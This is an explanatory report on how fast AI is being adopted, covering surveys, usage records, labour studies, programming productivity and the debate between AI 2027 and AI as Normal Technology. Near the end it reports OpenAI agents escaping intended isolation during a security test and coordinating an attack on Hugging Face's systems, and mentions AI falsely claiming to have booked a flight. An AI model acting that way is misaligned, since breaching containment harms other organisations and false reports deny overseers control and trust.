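The actual American figures from late 2025 are close to those in the example, but firm size explains less of the difference than the example suggests. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports 18% when it counts all firms equally and 32% when it weights the same survey by employment. The Atlanta survey, also weighted by employment, produced 78%. Weighting therefore accounts for only 14 of the 60 percentage points between 18% and 78%.

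Allen suggests several reasons for the rest. Businesses that answered the old Census question may assume the new one also refers to substantial use. About 10% of Census respondents said they didn't know whether their firm used AI, whereas the Atlanta survey went to senior managers. Those managers may also feel pressure to say their firms use AI because investors now expect it.

| Who is counted | What counts as use | Date | Result |
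|---|---|---|---|
| US firms (Census) | Any business function in the past two weeks | November 2025 | 17% |
| US firms (Census) | The same | Early October 2026 | 25% |
| US workers (Bick and co-authors) | Generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% |
| US workers (Bick and co-authors) | Daily use in the past week | November 2025 | 12% |
| US workforce (Atlanta survey) | Employer uses AI | November 2025 | 78% |
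| Ramp's business customers | Paid for AI that month | September 2026 | 56% |
| McKinsey's respondents | Employer regularly uses AI in at least one function | May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

Surveys of unusually keen people can also produce high figures. The investment bank Goldman Sachs found that 86% of the small businesses it surveyed in August 2026 used AI, about four times the Census rate for small firms. The businesses had all taken part in the bank's training programme, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Only 15% had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

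### The apparent stall of 2025

In November 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* argued that demand for AI at work looked "surprisingly flimsy". This mattered to investors because JPMorgan Chase calculated that AI revenue had to rise from about $50 billion a year to about $650 billion to justify planned spending on data centres and other infrastructure. Four sources seemed to support the article's claim. The employment-weighted Census rate had fallen by a percentage point to 11%, and adoption among Ramp's customers had levelled off at about 40%. In a survey by Jon Hartley of Stanford University and colleagues, use at work had dropped from 46% to 37% in three months. Bick and his co-authors found that daily use was 12.1% in August 2024 and 12.6% a year later.

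Adoption then rose on nearly every measure. Bick and his co-authors found that use at work grew faster in the three months to November 2025 than in any earlier period they had recorded. Ramp's figure passed 50% in 2026. The Census rate for the largest firms rose from about 30% in February to 40.7% in October.

The sceptics had read too much into short, noisy series. In the survey by Bick and his co-authors, daily use barely grew between August 2024 and August 2025, but it rose by 2.9 percentage points, to 12%, between November 2024 and November 2025. Depending on the months compared, the same survey showed stagnation or growth of almost a third. The fall of nine points in three months in Hartley's data should also have raised doubts about the measurement, since few people who find a tool useful stop using it in a single summer.

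### Is it spreading faster than the personal computer?

In the best-known comparison, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, about 55% of American adults had adopted generative AI for work or other purposes by August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release. About 20% had a personal computer at a similar stage after the first IBM PC came out in 1981, and about 30% used the internet at a similar stage after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995. ChatGPT alone had 800 million weekly users by October 2025, according to OpenAI. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) also argue in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that AI has spread unusually fast, and they add that electricity took over 30 years to reach farms after it reached cities.

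Comparing the spread of generative AI with that of electricity is unfair, because electricity required running a wire to each farm. ChatGPT arrived on phones and computers people already owned, over networks that had taken decades to build. The first IBM PC cost at least $1,565, while a new ChatGPT user paid nothing. These advantages help explain AI's fast adoption, but the adoption was still fast. A forecaster who assumed in 2022 that chatbots would take twenty years to reach half the population, as home computers did, would have been badly wrong.

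Narayanan and Kapoor object that access isn't use. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they cite an earlier result from Bick and his co-authors, that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Because most of them used it rarely, it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours. If the help cuts the time a task takes by a quarter, the saving is:

0.5% × 0.25 = 0.125%, up to 3.5% × 0.25 = 0.875%

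By this estimate, generative AI had reached two-fifths of the population but had saved less than 1% of the population's working time. Someone who bought a PC for the office in 1984 probably used it for much more than 1% of the day.

Use has since become more intensive. Bick and his co-authors estimated that workers spent 5.7% of their working hours using generative AI in August 2025, up from 4.1% nine months earlier, and that it saved 1.6% of all working time. Both estimates rely on workers' memories and beliefs about their own work. Both are still small, but the share of hours spent using generative AI grew by almost two-fifths in nine months and may not stay small for long.

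People also sometimes don't use a capability they have access to. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first model that reasons at length before answering. In August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that fewer than 1% of free users had been using such models on a typical day. After the company released GPT-5, which could choose the slower mode for users, the share rose to 7%, and among paying subscribers it rose from 7% to 24%. Usage had been low partly because users had to select these models from a menu, a design OpenAI could change in a day, rather than because of habits that take years to change.

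### What the companies' own records show

Usage records don't depend on people's memory. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) counts the output tokens, or fragments of words, that models produced for organisations paying for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to large customers. The total rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. New customers accounted for about half the growth. The rest came from existing customers, whose total nearly quadrupled, although a survey of adoption would have counted them as users throughout.

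The researchers examined who used the product at 1,764 organisations six months after each had adopted it. People early in their careers sent many more messages than senior staff, and marketing staff sent more than executives. Public companies that were customers tended to be larger and to spend more on research than other public companies, so they may have been better prepared to benefit. All five researchers were OpenAI employees or paid contractors. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of work, since a newer model may give a longer answer to the same question.

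Appel and colleagues studied how people and businesses used Anthropic's Claude in 2025. They distinguished automation, where a person hands over a task, from augmentation, where they work through it with the model. Automation made up 77% of business use through Anthropic's programming interface, which lets companies build Claude into their own software, compared with about half of conversations in the ordinary chat product. The most common business tasks tended to be among the more expensive ones, so price didn't seem to be the main obstacle. Companies had more trouble giving the model the information it needed, which may be spread across old databases and employees' memories. For some firms, organising that information will be the costly complementary investment.

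Use of agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, has grown especially quickly. The Tribune's *OpenAI flags AI adoption gap in Europe* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that weekly users at small and medium-sized EU businesses rose more than eightfold between early May and early October 2026. By the end of September, agents produced over half of the output tokens for OpenAI's business customers in the EU. Agents may write thousands of words for a single request, so their share of the work people wanted is probably lower.

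### What executives say it has done for their firms

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They asked how AI had affected each executive's firm over the previous three years and what effects the executive expected over the next three. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity. Sales per employee had risen by an average of 0.29% over the previous three years, and 28% of the executives never used AI themselves (@IT, *AIで生産性は上がらない？*, 2026).

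The executives expected much more from the next three years.

| Expected effect of AI over three years | Executives | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | +1.4% | +0.9% |
| Employment | −0.7% | +0.5% |

The employees in the table are about 3,000 Americans who answered the same questions, so part of the difference between employees and executives reflects the countries they work in. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.3%. But 60% of all the executives expected no effect on productivity, so most of the average gain came from an optimistic minority. A gain of 1.4% over three years is modest compared with the AI companies' forecasts. American output per hour grew by more than that every year in the late 1990s.

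An October 2026 revision of the study covers nearly 9,000 executives in seven countries, according to 24 Chasa. It puts the share of firms using AI at 78% and AI's contribution to productivity growth at 0.2 percentage points a year over the past three years, with essentially no effect on employment. The total three-year productivity gain would be about twice the earlier estimate, but the added countries make it hard to tell how much has changed.

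Executives know their own firms, but they can't observe what would have happened without AI, and "no effect" is an easy answer for somebody who hasn't measured one. The result could also fit a productivity J-curve, in which firms spend first and benefit later. McKinsey's respondents were more positive. In 2026, 37% reported that AI had improved their organisation's operating profit, but about the same share had reported a profit effect a year earlier. Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* (2026) also reports that the share using AI throughout the organisation had risen from 38% to 44% in a year, so wider use had not yet increased the share reporting a profit effect.

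Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, describes a dinner at which a personnel executive said they had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the money had bought. Rob Hornby, who jointly runs the consulting firm AlixPartners, told Peck that banks are stopping projects if they might be liable for an AI agent's mistakes. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, concluded that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside technology. He based this on flat profit margins and revenue per worker at S&P 500 companies other than the seven technology giants. Those figures also depend on wages, prices and demand, so they don't justify such a strong conclusion.

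### Experiments, tax records and jobs

Experiments with individual workers show clearer gains. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company gradually gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the less experienced ones about 30% more, while the best agents gained little. The job suited the technology unusually well, because each conversation was short and the assistant had learned from the company's best staff.

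In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard tested whether gains like these affect pay and working hours. In late 2023 and 2024, they surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, such as teaching, journalism and software development, and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. They compared changes in earnings and hours between workers who adopted chatbots and those who didn't, and between workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use and those whose employers didn't.

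"Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects", a study of Danish workers, found that chatbots had no effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations it covered. Its estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 1%. Users reported saving only about 3% of their time. Experiments have found much larger savings because researchers usually choose tasks where AI should help, whereas a teacher who saves half an hour on a worksheet still has to teach the class. The study is the strongest evidence that chatbots had little effect on pay and hours in their first two years, but it covers only Denmark and ends before most firms had tried AI agents.

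*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, gives a different impression of young workers, using data from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to employment in less exposed jobs. Older workers in the same occupations had done much better. An August 2026 update put the gap for the young at 19% and found no widespread displacement of workers in general.

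A 19% gap measures employment in exposed jobs relative to a comparison group, so it can be larger than the fall in exposed jobs. If employment in exposed jobs falls from 100 to 90 while employment in the comparison group rises from 100 to 111, the gap is 19% but the fall is 10%. Employers can produce such a gap by hiring fewer graduates, without dismissing any of their young staff.

Critics think AI may not be the cause. American interest rates rose sharply in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and technology companies had hired far too many people during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen tried to account for this by comparing jobs more and less exposed to AI within the same firm, which removes the effect of any shock that hits the whole firm equally. Their result also held when they excluded technology companies. But a firm short of money may cut junior programmers before junior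 nurses or warehouse staff for reasons unrelated to AI.

*Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), from the Budget Lab at Yale University, found no disruption in the American labour market as a whole. Since ChatGPT's release, the mix of occupations had changed only slightly faster than it did when computers and the internet arrived, and some of the change had begun before 2022. This doesn't contradict the payroll study, because young people in exposed jobs are such a small part of the workforce that even a large fall in their employment would barely alter the total.

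*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of corporate executives, found little sign of a near-term fall in total American employment. Large companies expected AI to reduce their workforces, while small ones expected modest growth. Employment was shifting from routine clerical jobs to skilled technical ones.

### Programming, where AI has spread fastest

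AI has probably changed programming more than any other occupation. Programmers work in text, the models were trained on huge amounts of published code, and a computer can test much of their output within seconds. A programmer can also install a new tool without waiting for a regulator's approval or redesigning a building.

In a 2025 test of AI's effect on speed, METR randomly decided whether 16 experienced programmers could use AI on each of 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. They took 19% longer with AI but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust self-reported time savings. The tools are now far better, and when METR tried to repeat the experiment, many programmers refused to do tasks without AI. These were presumably the people who thought they benefited most, so leaving them out would bias the result against AI.

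Later studies found large increases in the amount of code. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues reported that pull requests, the bundles of changes that programmers submit for others to review, had reached 2.09 times their baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's "AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?" (September 2026). Downloads didn't rise correspondingly.

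Some of the missing output may be in-house software, which the researchers couldn't count. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI. A program that a hospital writes for its own staff has value even if nobody downloads it. But downloads would also be weak if programmers were producing more code that few people wanted.

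### What happens when only part of the work gets faster

Brian Elliott, a workplace consultant, told Peck that AI had made writing code faster but hadn't sped up the process of deciding what to do with it. The effect of such a bottleneck follows from Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to show the limits of adding processors to a computer:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

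Here s is the share of the original time spent on the part of the work that gets faster, and k is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a program takes ten days, eight for writing code and two for agreeing what it should do and checking the result. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the writing takes 0.8 days and the whole job takes 2.8 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the writing took no time, the other two days would remain, so the job could never be more than five times faster.

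| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That part twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

The formula can give a rough idea of how the results of Demirer, Musolff and Yang fit together. An increase of 180% means 2.8 times as much coding, and an increase of 30% means 1.3 times as many releases. If both ratios measured speed, coding would have to account for about 36% of the work behind a release:

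1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) ≈ 1.3

That share is plausible, given how much time software teams spend on meetings, testing and repairs to old programs. But it isn't an estimate of the real share, because 180% is the largest effect they found and writing more code isn't the same as writing it faster.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the rest of the work stays the same. If the two days of checking become four because there is more code to read and nobody on the team wrote it, the job takes 4.8 days, which is only about twice as fast. Reviewing may be taking longer outside programming too. Fullstory, which sells software for analysing websites, reports that 80% of the professionals it surveyed spend more time reviewing work because of AI.

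Firms can ease the limit by changing what people check. A team might review only the riskiest changes, let another AI system examine the others, or drop a meeting that existed because programming mistakes used to be expensive. In the table, making the writing instant instead of ten times faster raises the overall speed-up from 3.6 to 5, while extending the tenfold improvement from 80% of the work to 95% raises it to 6.9. Speeding up work that AI had left untouched therefore gains more, but some of that work is done by customers, lawyers and regulators whom the firm can't reorganise.

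## Whether advanced AI will spread faster than earlier technologies

A firm that reorganises its own work around AI still depends on customers and regulators it can't reorganise. Researchers disagree about whether much more capable AI would overcome these obstacles quickly or spread over decades, as electricity did. The two best-known answers appeared within two weeks of each other in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, imagines AI transforming the world within a few years. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, expects the transformation to take decades.

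### The case for decades

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect it to automate most mental work eventually. But they argue that AI helps or harms people only when somebody uses it, and that use comes at the end of four stages, each of which can only happen so fast.

| Stage | What happens | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Researchers build more capable models | Computing power, cost, and a habit of crowding round popular ideas |
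| Applications | Developers turn models into products | The need to learn from real use, where mistakes are costly |
| Adoption | People and firms start using the products | The time it takes to change habits and learn the risks |
| Adaptation | Firms, professions and laws change | Negotiation, regulation and trial and error |

Narayanan and Kapoor write that their conclusion would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because faster progress wouldn't remove the other limits.

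They illustrate the second stage with AlphaZero, a program that played chess against itself for a few hours and became better than any human. A system that drives or treats patients can't practise like that because its mistakes hurt people, so developers have to expand real-world testing cautiously. Even where mistakes wouldn't hurt anyone, much of what an organisation knows is only in its employees' heads. Developers may have to learn it separately in each industry, and sometimes in each firm, and privacy rules can stop them from pooling what they learn. New knowledge about drugs or economic policy requires experiments on people, which societies rightly limit.

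High test scores don't show that a model has overcome these limits. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests remembering and applying legal knowledge, which language models are good at. Preparing a court filing takes judgement, and reasonable lawyers disagree about what a good one looks like. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is a general problem, because the tasks that are easiest to score tend to be the least like professional work.

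As evidence about adoption, Narayanan and Kapoor cite their earlier review of about 50 kinds of software that predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most used simple statistical formulas that are decades old, and none used modern methods. They attribute this mainly to safety concerns, because complex models can fail in ways that testing misses, as the sepsis software did in hospitals. But complex models often predict people's lives little better than simple ones, so agencies may have had little to gain from switching. If so, the review is weak evidence about how fast people adopt AI that clearly works better.

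Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that once AI can do a task cheaply, the task loses value, and people move to work that AI can't yet do. They expect more and more jobs to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it. On this view, no large part of the economy becomes automated all at once, because the set of valuable tasks keeps changing.

### The case for years

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company whose AI systems take over its research. According to *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025), the company has a fully self-improving AI by June 2027. Progress then becomes so fast that outside limits matter much less.

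Alexander replied to Narayanan and Kapoor on behalf of the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation. He argues that the boldest adopters determine how fast AI spreads, and that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious ones. Hospitals buy software slowly, but their doctors can consult ChatGPT between patients. Alexander, himself a doctor, cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

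He thinks this happened because a chatbot fits into existing work much as a new colleague does. A lawyer already knows how to ask a paralegal for help, and can ask a chatbot in the same words. Few people could have installed or properly used one of the old prediction formulas on their own. If AI needs less complementary investment than electric motors did, the forty-year wait in American factories is a poor guide to how fast AI will spread.

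Alexander also argues that AI companies, governments and armed forces matter far more than other adopters. AI companies are expert users, and few rules stop them from using their newest models immediately. Officials can use AI to write policy, and in a survey he cites, 51% of government employees used it daily or several times a week. By the summer of 2025 the US Defense Department had signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, more than a year before the equivalent event in *AI 2027*. Alexander thinks a company with superintelligent AI could use it to overcome other obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape.

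Bold adopters determine how fast a technology spreads only where they can act alone. A programmer can install a coding tool today, but a radiologist can't decide alone that Medicare will pay for a reading without a doctor. A signed military contract is also only deployment in the sense used for cars and chatbots, and doesn't show what soldiers do with the software. But Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because so much of it is secret, so their essay doesn't answer that part of the argument.

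### How each side answers the other

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor object that figures like the 76% don't show what doctors use AI for. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI in some way, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. These results weaken Alexander's best example, though they are now two years old and the models have improved greatly since.

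Narayanan and Kapoor have also tried to explain why AI seems to be spreading faster than they believe it is. In the 1990s, most people heard about the internet years before they could afford a computer, and they learned to use it gradually as prices fell. Today a new AI feature reaches everyone at once, and people have to decide immediately whether to use it. They write that removing that wait probably made diffusion slightly faster but made it feel dramatically faster. A reader of their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, accepted much of this but still thought they were underestimating diffusion, because AI companies' revenue has grown at some of the fastest rates ever recorded. Revenue is a better measure than sign-ups, since few people keep paying for something they tried once out of curiosity.

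The deepest disagreement is about recursive self-improvement. The AI Futures Project wrote in 2025 that it expected AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems would make most claims about AI's limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a better technical design can't remove a bottleneck outside the system. A drug trial that has to follow patients for five years takes five years, however clever its designer is. But a much better scientist might need fewer trials, because she would pick fewer drugs that fail.

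Narayanan and Kapoor admit in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the argument holds however fast methods improve, because self-improvement would make no difference if outside limits always held. They seem to accept that sufficiently capable systems might loosen those limits, so the main question is how much.

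Critics also complain that the thesis is hard to refute. The AI Futures Project couldn't get Narayanan and Kapoor to give a probability that transformative AI would arrive by any given date. It used their comparison with the gap between industrialisation and electrification to guess a timeline of 50 to 100 years. A reader of AI as Normal Technology asked what evidence would count against the thesis if fast and slow diffusion, and large and small harms, could all be normal. *AI is not normal technology* similarly objects that gradual effects at first wouldn't show that AI is like earlier technologies.

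Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept the charge. They call their central claim "almost tautological", meaning that many readers already accept that a long causal chain links better AI to social effects. They also say that forecasting scenarios for 2035 or 2045 makes sense only to people who share the other side's assumptions. Still, they have made testable predictions. When the AI Futures team asked what 2027 would look like, they said it would be much like 2025. They predicted that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

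The prediction about persuasion will be hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor describe an earlier evaluation of language models. Some of its tests only asked people whether they believed a claim after talking to the AI. Others had a small cost, such as donating a £20 bonus to charity. But people often give to charity willingly, so these tests don't show whether AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous.

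Alexander sees no reason to think today's best people have reached the limit of skill. In forecasting, for example, researchers identified superforecasters who beat the previous best, and others later found better ways to combine many people's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people improve because their tools improve, and that AI is one of those tools. This reply makes their prediction harder to refute, because any advance in AI may also help the people it is compared with.

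### Slow adoption as a sign of missing ability

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says large American companies haven't transformed their work with language models because it is hard to get humanlike labour out of the models, not because their managers are stodgy (quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*). In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) calls blaming slow diffusion "cope", a comforting excuse for missing capabilities.

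Patel compares AI with a new employee. Companies hire people all the time, although it is risky and expensive. They can't easily tell good applicants from bad ones, and a new person needs months to learn the job. An AI system that matched a skilled worker would be much easier to take on. It could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and a company that liked one copy could start another just like it. Patel also argues, using an example from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, that skilled and enterprising immigrants manage to join an economy at once and strong AGI could do whatever they do.

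Patel thinks the models lack continual learning, the ability to get better at a job by doing it. He describes a biologist who spends part of her day deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her this was a textbook problem that his field could easily train a model to solve. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point, because the biologist's laboratory prepares slides in its own way, her task next week will be different, and nobody would pay to train a new model for each task. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel that continual learning is a major gap.

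Patel uses AI companies' revenue to test whether AI can replace workers. Office and professional workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so companies would spend trillions on AI that could replace them. He wrote that AI companies' revenue was too low by four orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 10,000. He exaggerated, because Anthropic alone was by then earning at a rate of $9 billion to $10 billion a year, which puts the factor closer to 1,000. A gap of that size still supports his conclusion that the models of 2025 were not substitutes for workers.

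The comparison with hiring has a weakness, because ability alone doesn't get a person hired. A skilled foreign surgeon can wait years for a licence to practise, and an AI surgeon might wait longer, since courts and insurers already know how to deal with human surgeons. But only about a fifth of American workers hold an occupational licence, so licensing wouldn't keep the kind of system Patel describes out of most jobs.

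Patel would have made forecasts for 2026 similar to those of Narayanan and Kapoor, but he disagrees with them about what happens afterwards. He expects AI to spread through firms very quickly if continual learning arrives, while they expect adaptation to remain slow even then. Patel thinks AI may take another five to ten years to learn on the job at a human level, and that by 2030 AI companies will earn hundreds of billions of dollars without having automated all office work.

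### Fast, but not infinitely fast

Patel put his argument to Dario Amodei in February 2026 and published the conversation as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei called diffusion "very real". He described two fast exponential curves, one for what models can do and another, a little behind it, for their spread through the economy. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, but "not infinitely fast".

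His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. It is easy to set up and is the same product for everyone, yet individual developers and start-ups adopt it many months before a large food company does. The food company's lawyers have to approve it, its security staff have to test it, and its leaders have to justify spending perhaps $50 million and plan how 3,000 developers will start using it.

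This is a fairly good test of Patel's claim, because missing capability can't easily explain why two firms adopt the same product at different times. It isn't perfect, since a large company's old and tangled software may be harder for the model to work with. It also supports only the lag of months that Amodei described, while Narayanan and Kapoor argue for decades.

Amodei was much surer about the technology than about how soon it would bring in revenue. He gave a 90% chance that a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years, and his hunch, at about even odds, was that it would take one to three. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years later, or conceivably five. Fortune (2026) reported that this difference was the reason for Anthropic's relatively cautious spending.

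The uncertainty is expensive because a company has to order data centres a year or two before it needs them, so misjudging the date of adoption by one year could ruin a firm that was right about the technology. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to an annual rate of around $10 billion at the start of 2026. If that continued, it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Amodei said that if he bought enough computing power for that revenue and it came to only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

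Amodei also guessed that Anthropic's revenue growth would slow somewhat in 2026 because the economy is only so large, although the company had added another few billion dollars of revenue in January alone. He sells the product, so his forecasts deserve some suspicion, but here that gives him a reason to predict faster growth.

The 69-year gap between two median forecasts in a large survey of AI researchers doesn't show how long AI will take to spread. Respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but expected the full automation of labour only by 2116. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare these forecasts in a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, and treat the second date as including economic deployment. That reading would suggest a far longer delay than Amodei's five years. But respondents were told to think about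 feasibility, not adoption, in both cases, so the gap instead shows how strongly people react to the wording of a question.

### AI companies as their own first customers

If AI spreads quickly anywhere, it should be inside the companies that make it, where staff are experts, get new models first, and don't need an outside buyer's approval. This matters a great deal to the argument of *AI 2027*, in which adoption by a single AI company is enough to start recursive self-improvement.

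The most popular measure is the share of code that AI writes. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, and in April 2025 that the share was well over 30%. In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that AI was writing 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic, as he had predicted the year before. Both companies reported their own figures, and both sell AI coding tools.

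Amodei himself called the share of code lines written by AI "a very weak criterion". Writing 90% of the lines is much less than doing 90% of a software engineer's tasks, which include setting up systems and testing features. Even if AI did all of today's tasks, engineers might move on to managing it. Patel added that compilers, which translate human instructions into machine code, have long written nearly all the code that computers run.

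*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, uses a more demanding milestone, the "automated coder", which it defines as AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A company could get 90% of its code from AI and still be far from that point if it needed people to write the rest and decide what to build.

Amodei estimated in February 2026 that coding models made Anthropic's work 15 to 20% faster overall, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. At 20%, the staff finish twelve months' work in ten, which is useful but far from an intelligence explosion. Patel reminded him that programmers in a METR experiment believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Amodei answered that Anthropic was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself, and that it could see the gains in how often it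 released new models.

He expects the speed-up to grow smoothly, perhaps to 25% and then 40%. He said that, because of Amdahl's law, Anthropic first has to remove whatever still prevents AI from doing the whole job.

Whether AI research speeds up without limit depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up research and how much harder the next improvement is to find. Suppose each improvement makes research 20% faster, but the next takes 30% more research because the easy ideas have gone. If the first takes 12 months, the second takes 12 × 1.3 / 1.2 = 13 months, so progress slows even though AI is helping more. If each improvement needs only 10% more research than the last, the second takes 11 months, the third about 10, and the time keeps shrinking. The share of code that AI writes doesn't show which case applies.

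People outside AI companies have little chance of measuring either rate. Sarma and colleagues recommend that the companies develop standard ways to track how much of their research AI is doing, because outsiders' estimates from indirect signs would be far less reliable. They note that each company has reasons not to publish such figures alone, because the figures could help competitors or attract regulators.

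Patel also objected that if better coding models gave their makers a large advantage, the company with the best one should pull ahead, yet the top companies keep changing places every few months. Amodei replied that a 5% advantage had been too small to notice and that the effect was only now becoming visible. He expects it to grow, so a lasting lead for one company over the next few years would support his view.

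### What the rivals agree about

In November 2025 Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a joint essay with Narayanan and Kapoor in Asterisk, titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, brought them together and wrote the first draft. According to the essay, several of them had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none.

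In "Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology", proponents of the two views agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Until then, people whose tasks AI takes over can usually move to other tasks, and industries will hand over work gradually as they come to trust the systems. Both sides also agree that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade, because it would be better than people at moving to the new tasks too.

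The agreement is limited because the two sides still disagree about whether strong AGI is coming. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to require long experience in the real world, which would limit the pace, and don't think anyone can build it in a laboratory. They think people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. In November 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035.

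The essay made several predictions that events in 2026 have begun to test.

| Prediction | Deadline | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI may match experts on nearly all existing benchmarks | 2027 or 2028 | Plausible |
| AI may still fail at simple tasks, such as booking a flight | End of 2029 | Undecided |
| AI won't work alone for long periods | Until strong AGI | In doubt |
| AI won't independently discover new science | Early 2029 | In doubt |
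| Strong AGI probably won't arrive | Before 2029 | Holding so far |

The prediction about benchmarks looks plausible. It covered tests of general knowledge, programming and AI research, and even ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles meant to measure progress towards AGI. The near-perfect score on FrontierMath's hardest section suggests how quickly models can reach top scores on such tests. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a model could beat experts at a programming test and still be unable to replace a software engineer. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen also see a gap between scores and useful work but think it is smaller, and they treat some of the tests as important evidence of how close AI research is to being automated.

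METR estimates that one model can complete tasks that take people at least 16 hours, though it succeeds only half the time. That already seems to count against what the essay says about AI working alone, but a model that fails this often still needs someone to check its work.

A more worrying example came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the three-day attack. The agents were evidently able to work together for a long time without human direction, though not reliably.

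Mathematics provides the strongest evidence against the prediction about science. In "Sharing AI progress in mathematics" (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it hadn't released, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI says the others could contain errors. If mathematics counts as science and a good share of the results are both new and correct, the prediction failed more than two years before its deadline. The evidence from biology is weaker. Anthropic said in September that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, but a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

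All five authors thought that AI might do well on average and still make absurd mistakes that no travel agent would, such as failing to book a flight and then claiming to have booked it. Amodei told Patel that scores on a standard test of using a computer had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in a little over a year, but that models needed to become more reliable before firms could deploy them widely for this work. *AI 2027* expects the remaining flaws to disappear within ten years, and plausibly within five, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take much longer.

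### How AI 2027 has done so far

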